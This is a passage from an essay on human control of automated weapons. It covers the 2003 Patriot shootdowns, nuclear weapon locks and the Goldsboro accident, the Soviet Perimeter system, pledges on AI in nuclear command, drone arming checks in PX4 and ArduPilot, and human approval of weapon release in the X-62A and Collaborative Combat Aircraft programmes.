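An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement, finding that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. The crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do, under commanders who encouraged them to believe the system. Hawley also doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action, according to the Washington Post.

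Riggs's account of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, gives some support to the board's point about the evidence. The second F/A-18 suddenly appeared on that battery's screen as a missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The information that exposed the error was therefore available to a crew with time to look at it.

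The forward battery had already launched its missiles, however. To abort them, somebody would have had to doubt the target within seconds, and the tactical director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch. Central Command found that the reports from the two batteries and the command post had made everyone increasingly confident. These reports came from linked units using the same kind of radar and software, so a single fault could have misled all three, and their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent sightings would have been.

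An abort control is useful when a launch looks wrong to the crew, but the crews saw nothing wrong with this one and celebrated when their screens showed that the target had been destroyed.

### Boredom, drills and trust

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, wrote to ask how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, whose laboratory received the question, did not think better discipline would solve the problem. People are poor at watching a machine that almost always works. When something unusual happens, they must work out what is going on before they can judge whether to intervene, whereas a person who has been controlling the engagement throughout already knows.

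Cuts to training made this harder. After 1991, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and required less experience of them, because it assumed that more automation left them less to learn. The board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgement, and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the posts that controlled firing. Tests had already shown that the computer could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training and procedures did not cover this. The tracing condition is meant to expose this kind of gap between the people who knew about the weakness and those who had to make decisions while using the system.

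American policy already required "positive human control" of such systems. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if a person was at the console. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

Over-trust is only part of the explanation. Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait struggle for weeks with false missile tracks. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at them not to shoot, and the soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly brought down an F/A-18. The day after White's death, the same forward battery saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers did not believe the display and did not fire. These soldiers knew that the system made mistakes but had no dependable way to recognise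 one, partly because Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for them to practise on.

Hawley warns against blaming the operators and traces their errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. He had predicted this kind of accident in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral judge of whether he was right, but the Defense Science Board separately reached a similar view. It found that operating Patriot largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to Iraq. It also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very badly and that air defence units could not share a reliable picture of the sky.

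### What a separate order to fire would have changed

Under the two-message rule in the later American safety guidance, readying a launcher would not have been enough to fire it. The tactical director's order would have readied the launchers without causing the launch he did not intend, and he or the crew could have used the remaining seconds to check the target's speed.

He might still have ordered a launch a few seconds later. His screen showed a missile, other units agreed, and the troops below expected chemical weapons. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado seem to have deliberately decided to fire because of a similar mistake. When everyone believes a false track, requiring a separate firing message only provides time, which helps only if someone uses it to check the track.

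That time matters when the missile is real. Bertuccelli estimated that detecting a launch took about 20 seconds, checking the target another 10 to 60, and preparing the interceptor 20 more, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes, so even with the shortest flight and the slowest check, about 80 seconds remained for the interception. Against a single missile, a crew would probably have time for a separate order that took a few seconds. But if ten missiles arrived together and one crew checked them in turn, the checks alone would take between 100 seconds and ten minutes. At the slower rate, most of the missiles would land before the crew had checked them.

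The stakes also favour firing. Bertuccelli assumed that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, and a mistaken launch fewer than ten. Let p be the probability that a track is a real missile, and suppose that an interceptor always hits. If a missed missile costs 1,000 lives and a mistaken launch costs 10, firing has the lower expected cost when

1,000p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10/1,010, which is about 1 per cent.

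On these numbers, a crew should fire even if 98 out of 100 such tracks are false. This is probably the best argument for automatic fire, but it works only if the crew must either fire at once or never fire. If a crew can check the target's speed and still intercept it in time, the check adds almost no risk and may save an aircraft. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. A computer applying the 1 per cent rule might have fired at nearly all of them.

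Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm people and that defending against one requires a high level of automation. He also warns of operators who trust the system too little and interfere when it needs freedom to act. The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements against Iraqi missiles in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths.

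After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Approval from a distant headquarters can easily take longer than a ballistic missile's flight, and in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept, so the order's effect on missile defence was never tested.

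### What the Army changed

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) describes satellite radio for battalion command posts, better software for identifying and matching tracks, and revised tactics. These measures address the isolation of the batteries and the false tracks. The announcement mentions no change to the launcher switch or to what happens when a launcher returns to ready.

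The Army also tried to move the decision to fire from the small crews in the vans to a new Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post. Hawley describes the centre as modelled on the combat centres of Navy cruisers. It would take over the decision if it could give a better picture of the sky without taking too long. But when the Army tested the centre in 2006 together with new software, the crews were poorly trained and too often shot down friendly aircraft in the exercises.

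By 2017, the Army had added further oversight of firing decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications. Hawley still thought the training was too short, and similar mistakes continued to occur in tests when events departed from the script. The Air Force kept its authority over Patriot launches. The U.S. Army (2021) later described IBCS, a new command system meant to link different sensors and weapons in one network, as the direct replacement for Patriot's command posts.

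Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the head of the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, says that future defences against large numbers of drones and missiles should be able to fire without involving a person (Defense One, *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, 2025). He wants the system to choose the interceptor itself once it has positively identified the threat, but in 2003 Patriot's computers wrongly identified both aircraft as missiles.

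## Locks and launch authority on nuclear weapons

People who argued for letting Patriot fire by itself assumed that a mistaken launch would kill far fewer people than a missed missile. A mistake with a nuclear weapon could destroy a city or start a war, so designers have to make both kinds of error very rare. The Department of Defense's handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President has authorised it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. Insiders call this the "always/never rule".

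### Always against never

The "always" and "never" halves of the rule need different kinds of engineering. "Always" requires reliability, the probability that the weapon works as designed, while "never" requires safety, which depends on how the weapon fails. A weapon that cannot detonate at all is perfectly safe, even though it is completely unreliable.

Under the "never" requirement, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal handling must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million before the enabling signals arrive. For the "always" requirement, according to the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), US Strategic Command measures how likely crews are to receive a valid launch message and complete every step that follows.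 A crew that refuses a valid order counts as a failure under this measure.

Adding locks helps one half and hurts the other, though not equally. Suppose a weapon has n independent locks, all of which must open. Each opens by mistake with probability p, and each sticks shut after a proper order with probability q. Then

chance of an accident = pⁿ, and chance of a dud = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly nq.

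If each lock has a 1/1,000 chance (p) of opening when it shouldn't and a 1/1,000 chance (q) of staying shut when it should open, going from two locks to three cuts the chance of an accident from one in a million to one in a billion. The chance of a dud rises only from about two in 1,000 to three in 1,000. If accidents and duds depended only on independent locks, preventing one would barely conflict with preventing the other.

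They conflict much more over readiness. In early American weapons, the fissile material was kept apart from the explosives until someone armed the bomb. In the late 1950s, the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which contained the fissile material permanently, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted some bombers on continual alert with weapons ready to use. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of the non-nuclear part of American weapons, concluded in a 1959 study that high readiness made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The Joint Chiefs had been more confident, pointing to four separate control mechanisms and calling the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor".

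### One safeguard for each question

Sandia developed the best-known nuclear lock, the permissive action link (PAL), for political reasons. The Eisenhower administration had shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies, and the Kennedy administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use them without the President's consent, according to Sandia Lab News. A PAL prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without entering the right code. Entering the code permits these steps but does not set off the weapon.

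Other safeguards answer different questions:

| Safeguard | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Has someone with authority released the weapon? | Whether the weapon is heading for a target or sitting in a burning aircraft |
| Two-person rule | Is anyone acting alone? | Whether both people are following a genuine order |
| Human-intent signal | Did a person deliberately enable the weapon? | Whether that person had authority |
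| Flight sensor | Is the weapon moving as it would in a real attack? | Whether anyone ordered the attack |

The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. The flight sensor works like the locks in an artillery fuze. It might use accelerometers to keep the arming circuit from working until the weapon has moved as it would in a real launch or release.

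No single device could replace all these safeguards, because each covers a case that another misses. If a bomber crashed on take-off after its crew had entered a valid code, the PAL would already be open, but the flight sensor should still block the bomb. If two officers conspired to launch a missile, the sensor would detect a real flight and would not block the warhead, but the officers would lack the code. Designers could have one computer combine the safeguards' outputs into a single "enable" signal, but a fault in that computer could then defeat all the safeguards at once, which is known as a common-cause failure.

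The Department of Defense therefore requires two independent "stronglinks" in each modern weapon's firing system, barriers that keep electrical energy away from the parts needed for detonation. One opens only on the human-intent signal and the other only on the flight signal. Engineers choose signal patterns that lightning or static electricity would be extremely unlikely to produce. They also include "weaklinks", parts essential for detonation that fail in a fire or crash before the stronglinks can fail.

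A person must enter the intent signal, and the weapon cannot store it. This is stricter than the two-message rule for armed robots, under which software may send both messages. But the person who enters the signal may not be the one who decided to use the weapon. American missile and submarine crews wait for a code from outside, and only the President has the authority to order nuclear use. The two-person rule governs access to the weapons and does not require anyone else to approve that order. If a President believed a false warning of attack and ordered a launch, the locks could all work as designed and still allow it.

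### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from it. Either could have produced an explosion about 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Both bombs were set to "safe". Sandia's engineers examined the parts and reported the next month, and the National Security Archive later published their findings.

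As the aircraft broke up, it pulled out the pins meant to keep each bomb's arming sequence from starting. The first bomb's parachute opened and the sequence continued, but the arm/safe switch stayed at "safe", which prevented a detonation. The bomb landed largely intact.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery the bomb needed. The bomb hit the ground in free fall, and the impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed". The impact also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate.

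Several of these barriers depended on evidence that the bomb had left the aircraft, and a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating bomber goes through much of what a deliberately dropped bomb does. On the first bomb, only the switch still showed that nobody had meant to use it. The breakup of the aircraft was a common-cause failure, so the barriers gave less protection than their number suggested.

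Officials and later critics mostly agree that the switch on the first bomb held, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. The government long maintained that the bombs' safety devices left little or no danger to the public, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. But Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, reviewed the accident eight years later and found that only one simple low-voltage switch had prevented "a major catastrophe". He wrote that three of the four safety devices had failed, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) reported after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained his memo. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense at the time of the inquiry, also attributed the outcome to chance.

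The critics have the better argument, mainly because the impact of the second bomb turned the same type of switch that the first bomb's safety had depended on, and that type had failed in other incidents. This doesn't establish how likely a detonation was, however, since the first bomb came down by parachute and avoided such an impact. Even careful readers of the Sandia report have confused the two bombs. The Archive's editor originally identified the second as the closer call, and corrected this after hearing from Schlosser.

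Jones concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough to fly on airborne alert. The Pentagon ended those flights only in 1968, after further crashes in Spain and Greenland spread radioactive material. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers warned that they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons were in an accident. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual replacement were enough, since no weapon had ever detonated by accident. That record was weak evidence that the weapons met a limit of one in a million, because even if the risk were one in 100 per accident, 100 accidents would pass without a detonation more than a third of the time.

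### Perimeter and the problem of silence

The American locks prevent launch by default. If an attack killed everyone able to send the codes, the locks would still prevent unauthorised use, but crews who needed a code would be unable to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, informally the Dead Hand, for this situation.

Perimeter's existence and general purpose are well documented. Colonel Valery Yarynich of the Soviet rocket forces, whose job was to perfect it, has an obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012) that describes it as a "partially automatic" system for retaliating if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. The Soviets deployed it within two years of the 1983 false alarm in which the officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was mistaken, according to a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*.

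The details depend largely on what a few retired insiders have said. In the usual account, the system worked in roughly this order:

1. During a crisis, the leadership switched it on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions. General Varfolomei Korobushin, in a 1992 interview relayed by Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine*, listed light, radioactivity and overpressure.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the military command.
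4. If it found signs of an attack and no contact, authority to launch passed to a small duty crew in a protected bunker.

Accounts disagree about the fourth step. An extract from a 2009 *Wired* article, in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, attributes to Yarynich the aim of guaranteeing "an automatic Soviet response" once sensors had detected a devastating blow. Other accounts that draw on him include the duty crew in the chain, which fits the description "partially automatic". If those accounts are right, the conditions permitted a launch but did not trigger one, as they would have if the system went directly from sensors to missiles.

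Even with a crew in the bunker, whether people were in control would depend on the crew's orders. In Perimeter, silence from Moscow counted as part of the evidence for launching, whereas under the American rules silence leaves the weapons locked. Apart from the system's own sensors, the officers would have had little to help them tell a destroyed headquarters from a broken link. They were a real safeguard if they could refuse to launch, but if they had to launch whenever the conditions were met, they were in much the same position as the tank commander with the green lamp. The public accounts do not establish what their orders were.

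Perimeter may also have made war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Yarynich and another Russian source telling *Wired* that the system's purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate could wait to see whether a warning was false, instead of having to act on it before losing the ability to respond. This is plausible, and it would work even if the Americans knew nothing about the system, because only Soviet leaders had to be reassured. But Yarynich had helped to build Perimeter, and waiting is safer only if the automatic part does not itself make a mistake.

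### Promises about artificial intelligence

Governments now make promises about human control of nuclear weapons with AI specifically in mind. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have made a broader commitment covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually known as resolution 80/23, quotes both commitments.

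The word "informing" matters because, under the American and Chinese wording, software could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. A human officer also gave the order that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, and he was acting on a false track. In a speech in late 2026, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast AI processing could shorten the time for deliberation in a crisis, although he accepted that it might also identify threats more accurately (reported in Karim (2026), *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons Ahead*).

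American law is somewhat broader than the statement with China. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists weapon functions, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* summarises this as a requirement for meaningful human control, which is stronger than the text it quotes. The section states policy and reads more like a principle than a prohibition. A Senate bill, S.4113, would go further by barring the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The bill would not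 stop AI from influencing the warning on which a President acts.

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23 demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to the Singaporean analysis *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (RSIS, 2026).

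The United States was among the states that voted against the resolution, despite its affirmation the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote to the Trump administration's wider opposition to international controls on AI. The vote did not withdraw Biden's statement, but it shows how little such a statement binds the next president.

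The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the parties' meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

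None of these commitments lets one country check what another has done. Resolution 80/23 calls only for voluntary reports, "without prejudice to national security". Inspection would be hard even between willing governments, because inspectors would have to examine warning and command software that could reveal weaknesses to an attacker. A government could also change the software after the inspectors left. Inspectors who found a person at the console would still have to work out whether that person could refuse.

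*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI, distinguishes two ways a state can make a promise believable. The distinction also applies to nuclear weapons. A state can "tie its hands" with a public pledge, so that breaking it would damage the state's reputation, or it can take a step that makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible. The pledges on nuclear AI are the first kind, and the threat to reputation is weak when outsiders can't see a breach. A permissive action link is closer to the second kind. It physically stops a crew without the code from using the weapon, so the President does not have to rely on the crew's word, but foreign governments still have to rely on the President's word.

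## Pre-flight checks, arming and mission software in uncrewed aircraft

PX4 and ArduPilot are free, open-source autopilots, programs that balance and steer a drone. Anyone can inspect their code, unlike the locks on American nuclear weapons. Both programs test the aircraft before a flight and keep its motors off until someone arms them.

### What keeps the propellers still

A PX4 vehicle has three power states, according to PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration*. While it is disarmed, its motors and actuators have no power. While it is pre-armed, the propellers stay locked but less dangerous parts, such as an aeroplane's flaps, have power. Once it is armed, everything has power and the propellers may be turning.

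Before arming, the autopilot checks for faults such as missed calibration, wrong settings and bad sensor data. According to ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks*, a pilot normally cannot arm an aircraft that has one of these faults. Passing the checks does not itself arm the aircraft. ArduPilot's *Arming / Disarming*, a guide to ground vehicles, gives two reasons for making arming a separate step: the motors should not turn before the user is ready to drive, and the vehicle should not move before the autopilot is ready. The checks cover only the autopilot's readiness, so the user has to signal their own with a stick or a switch.

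On an aircraft with a safety switch, normal arming needs three things together:

armed = arm command AND checks passed AND safety switch released.

In these aircraft, one of the conditions for arming is always a command, whereas Patriot's automatic mode required several conditions at once, none of which was an order to fire. PX4 repeats its checks ten times a second, but passing them does not by itself start a drone's propellers. Older ArduPilot code, in a copy at the Naval Postgraduate School, has the same structure. Its arming routine includes the checks and reports failure if the aircraft does not pass them.

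The arming command need not come from a person. ArduPilot's *Arming the motors* lists these ways to give it: a joystick button, a radio switch and a message in MAVLink, the format drones and ground stations use to communicate. A program can send that message as easily as a pilot can. The design separates readiness from command but, like the Pentagon's two-message rule, does not specify whether a person must give the command.

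The safety switch is usually a button on the aircraft. In PX4, the switch prevents arming while it is set to "safe". ArduPilot's *Safety Switch* describes a switch that blocks arming and also cuts the signals to the motors.

Adding this switch to the checks made the main light harder to interpret. In *AC 3.6 safety switch operation*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, a user complained that after a software update the light blinked yellow until he pressed the switch. Without a ground station, he could no longer tell whether the other checks had passed until he pressed it, which removed a safeguard. Like the tank loader's "up", the yellow light now had two meanings, since it could indicate a failed check or just that the switch had not been pressed.

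### Forced arming

ArduPilot's pilots can get past a failed check in two ways. They can disable checks in the settings, which the developers warn against except for bench tests, or they can force the aircraft to arm despite the failure. Forcing removes "checks passed" from the formula above, so the protection then depends on the pilot being right about every fault the checks might have found. A pilot who forces arming because he knows a compass warning is false may also override a gyroscope fault he has not noticed.

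The safety switch still offers some protection because it acts directly on the motor signals. According to ArduPilot's documentation, the motors stay off while the switch is on "safe", even after forced arming. The one exception is a fixed-wing aircraft in manual mode, if someone has also changed a setting so that the switch does not cut the motor signals.

Disabling pre-flight checks can be riskier than overriding them for a single flight, since the setting may stay in place after the bench test that justified it. The next pilot then sees no warning, and the aircraft reports that it is ready because it no longer checks for the fault.

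### One quadcopter from power-on to take-off

The pilot also chooses a flight mode, which determines how the aircraft responds once it is armed. In a stabilised mode, the pilot steers and the autopilot keeps the aircraft level. In an automatic mode, the aircraft follows stored waypoints, and in "return to launch" it flies back to where it started. The table shows the sequence for a quadcopter that runs ArduPilot, has a safety switch and takes off in a stabilised mode.

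| Step | What the autopilot checks | Who commands | What can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot connects the battery | Sensors, calibration and settings | Nobody | Nothing |
| The pilot presses the safety switch | The same, and whether the switch is still on "safe" | The pilot, standing at the aircraft | Nothing, because the motors are disarmed |
| The pilot selects a flight mode | Whether the aircraft has the data that the mode needs, such as a satellite position | The pilot, by radio | Nothing |
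| The pilot holds the throttle down and the yaw stick to the right | Whether all enabled checks have passed | The pilot, by radio | The propellers, which may start to turn |
| The pilot raises the throttle | The radio link, battery and navigation | The pilot, with the autopilot balancing the aircraft | The whole aircraft |

The pilot has to make some important checks that the autopilot does not. ArduPilot's *Pre-Flight Checklist (Copter)* has the pilot spin up the propellers on the ground to confirm that each turns the right way. The pilot also has to check whether a child is standing beside the aircraft, because the autopilot's listed checks do not cover that.

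Arming can also expire. According to PX4's *Basic Concepts*, a vehicle usually disarms itself after landing, or if the pilot does not take off quickly enough. The older ArduPilot code does this with a counter that runs while the aircraft is on the ground with its throttle low. ArduPilot's emergency stop, however, halts the motors without disarming them. The pilot can restart them without passing the checks, so the vehicle may not be safe to touch even when its propellers are still.

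Once the quadcopter is flying, some checks trigger actions. If it loses its radio link, runs low on battery or can no longer determine its position, a failsafe can make it return or land without waiting for the pilot. QGroundControl, a ground-station program, lets users choose whether a drone that crosses a virtual fence flies home, lands, or only reports the breach and leaves the pilot to decide what to do.

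Failsafes trigger actions because doing nothing is safe on the ground, but a drone that stopped its motors in the air would fall. The pilot chooses the action in advance, and a sensor reading determines when it happens. A false alarm before take-off delays the pilot by a few minutes. In flight, a false alarm may bring a healthy drone home, or land it on a road or in a lake if the pilot chose "land" without thinking about what would be underneath.

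### A monitor that cannot send commands

Software that only checks whether a drone is ready doesn't need the ability to arm it. A read-only monitor receives the aircraft's telemetry (the measurements and status reports it sends by radio) and shows "ready" or "not ready". The monitor has no channel for sending commands, so a bug in it can't directly start a motor.

A monitor that only receives telemetry can show the wrong status for the drone. PX4 sends its list of failed checks when the list changes and when a ground station connects. If the radio link drops just after the last fault clears, the monitor may keep showing "ready" while the battery fails. The monitor also can't request a missed message, because it has no channel for sending. The engineer can reduce this problem by blanking the display when no telemetry has arrived for a few seconds.

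PX4 puts only some of the check results into its general status message, so a monitoring program that relies on that message could miss a fault that appears in the full list. Ground stations may also show a pre-armed vehicle as "disarmed". PX4's developers admit that this is technically incorrect but call it "safe" because the propellers are locked, though the flaps can still move.

Even an accurate monitor can become part of a trigger. If the pilot arms the drone whenever the display turns green, he is doing the same job as the tank commander with the green lamp. A second program that reads "ready" and sends an arm command has the same effect. In both cases, a sensor report starts the motors even though the monitor has no command channel.

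MAVLink carries telemetry and commands over the same connection, so a software update could add command-sending code to a monitor built without it. A receive-only radio would prevent the monitor from sending commands until somebody changed the hardware.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

Combat aircraft raise a harder problem, because the software that flies them may have learned to fly instead of following rules that engineers wrote. The US Air Force tested such software in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that experimental programs can fly. *Up to Speed* (Strauss, 2024) reports that programmers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights led up to an air combat demonstration, in which the aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and then flew nose-to-nose against its opponent.

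Two safeguards constrained the machine-learning software that flew the aircraft. The aircraft's computers limit how experimental software may fly it and hand control back if the software exceeds a limit. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat during a mock dogfight with a crewed F-16, a safety pilot sat behind him throughout, according to Shield AI (2024), the company that supplied the software.

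The safeguards catch different errors. Flight limits can act faster than a person, but only on what engineers can express as numbers, such as speed or height. A safety pilot may notice a manoeuvre that is dangerous even though it stays within every limit. Like the operator of a Patriot system in automatic mode, he is on the loop, but he has better evidence because he can see the other aircraft through the canopy and feel what his own is doing. The mock dogfights tested whether the software could fly and fight safely. They did not test whether it could tell an enemy from a friend, because everyone knew in advance which aircraft was the opponent.

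By September 2026, such mock dogfights within visual range had become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned to move on to combat beyond visual range, where a safety pilot would lose much of his advantage because he would have to judge the opponent from a screen.

The software changes averaged nearly 4,800 lines per flight. That pace is feasible on one test aircraft with pilots aboard to take over, but an air force could hardly sustain it across hundreds of uncrewed aircraft if it had to prove again after every change that they were safe to fly.

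### Mission software sold separately

The Air Force plans to have at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) by 2032. These are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two models are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Both use the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for the messages that pass between an aircraft and the software that directs it.

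The standard divides the software into two parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and comes from the aircraft's maker. Mission autonomy handles tactics and can come from another company, according to the slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025). For example, the mission software might tell the flight software to fly to a certain point, and the flight software would work out how to move the control surfaces. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands a unit that develops tactics for these aircraft, compared mission software to "the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

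Officials give two main reasons for the split. One is that engineers can update mission software without affecting airworthiness, the assurance that an aircraft is safe to fly. *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's July 2026 announcement of the standard's publication, explains that this is possible because mission software is separate from the safety-critical systems. The other reason is that the Air Force does not have to keep buying software from the company that built the airframe if any compliant program can run on any compliant aircraft.

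Tests support the commercial claim. Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the Air Force had integrated outside companies' software into both models. A YFQ-44A later switched from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's own during a single flight, according to the standard's official web page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. The page also claims that users can move software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". The in-flight switch shows that the connection works, but not that the second program would make good decisions after a few hours' preparation. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that when several companies' products have to work together, the boundaries between layers of autonomy are often ambiguous and take considerable human effort to sort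 out.

Isolating the mission software from the flight software should keep a bug in the mission software from corrupting the code that keeps the aircraft in the air. However, the mission software can still send a valid instruction to fly to the wrong place or follow the wrong aircraft, and the flight software may carry it out.

Fast updates to mission software also create a risk that airworthiness rules do not cover. An update might leave the flight software unchanged but alter how the aircraft classifies targets, and possibly what it would attack. The aircraft would be as airworthy as before, but engineers would need to repeat the tests of how it classifies targets after each update, even when the airframe tests still hold.

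### Where weapon release sits

The Air Force's scheme lists A-GRA under autonomy and two other standards under weapons (Liu and Noble, 2026, *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*). The Weapon Open System Architecture divides up the software inside a munition, including its guidance, its fuze and the services it needs before release. The Universal Armament Interface standardises the connection between aircraft and weapon. Commands use another format, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI).

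This arrangement separates components that different companies build, but it does not by itself require a human decision between the mission software and the missile. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) describes a format for "machine-to-machine" command, and a message can follow that format without originating in a human decision. Liu and Noble list "auths", presumably authorisations, among the radio messages that engineers want to streamline, but do not explain who grants them or what they permit. Neither their slides nor the Air Force's 2025 slides contain a rule on who approves a shot.

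Such a rule may exist elsewhere. The Air Force could require the aircraft to keep its weapons locked until it receives a message that only a pilot's controls can generate. This would not require changing how A-GRA divides the software. But the weapon architecture is not public, according to Open Arsenal's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)*, so outsiders cannot check it for such a rule.

### The missile tests of 2026

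In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in the programme's first live-fire test. The missile was inert and the target existed only as data, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). In earlier flights, the aircraft had carried inert missiles without releasing them, and engineers had used a simulated environment to confirm that it executed operators' commands precisely.

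In October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from his cockpit for the first time. He sent broad tactical instructions, and the aircraft's software worked out the manoeuvres, according to Executive Gov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. The combat tasks were simulated. The same month, Stassis (2026) reported on another company's aircraft in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. "Fully autonomous" here describes how the aircraft flew, not how it would use weapons.

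In November, the YFQ-42A became the first aircraft of its kind to fire an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay, according to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026). The target was again digital. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reported that both models were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, where they could operate alongside the Air Force's existing aircraft.

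The two firings are good evidence that the aircraft can carry a missile and release it on command, but weak evidence about targeting, because testers can specify exactly where a digital target is and what it is. Patriot's launchers also worked in 2003, but the identification of the aircraft failed.

### What officials promise about human approval

In its July statement, in DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the Air Force promises that its Collaborative Combat Aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides on release. Yet in the same statement, General Dale White, who manages the programme, praises the aircraft's ability to carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

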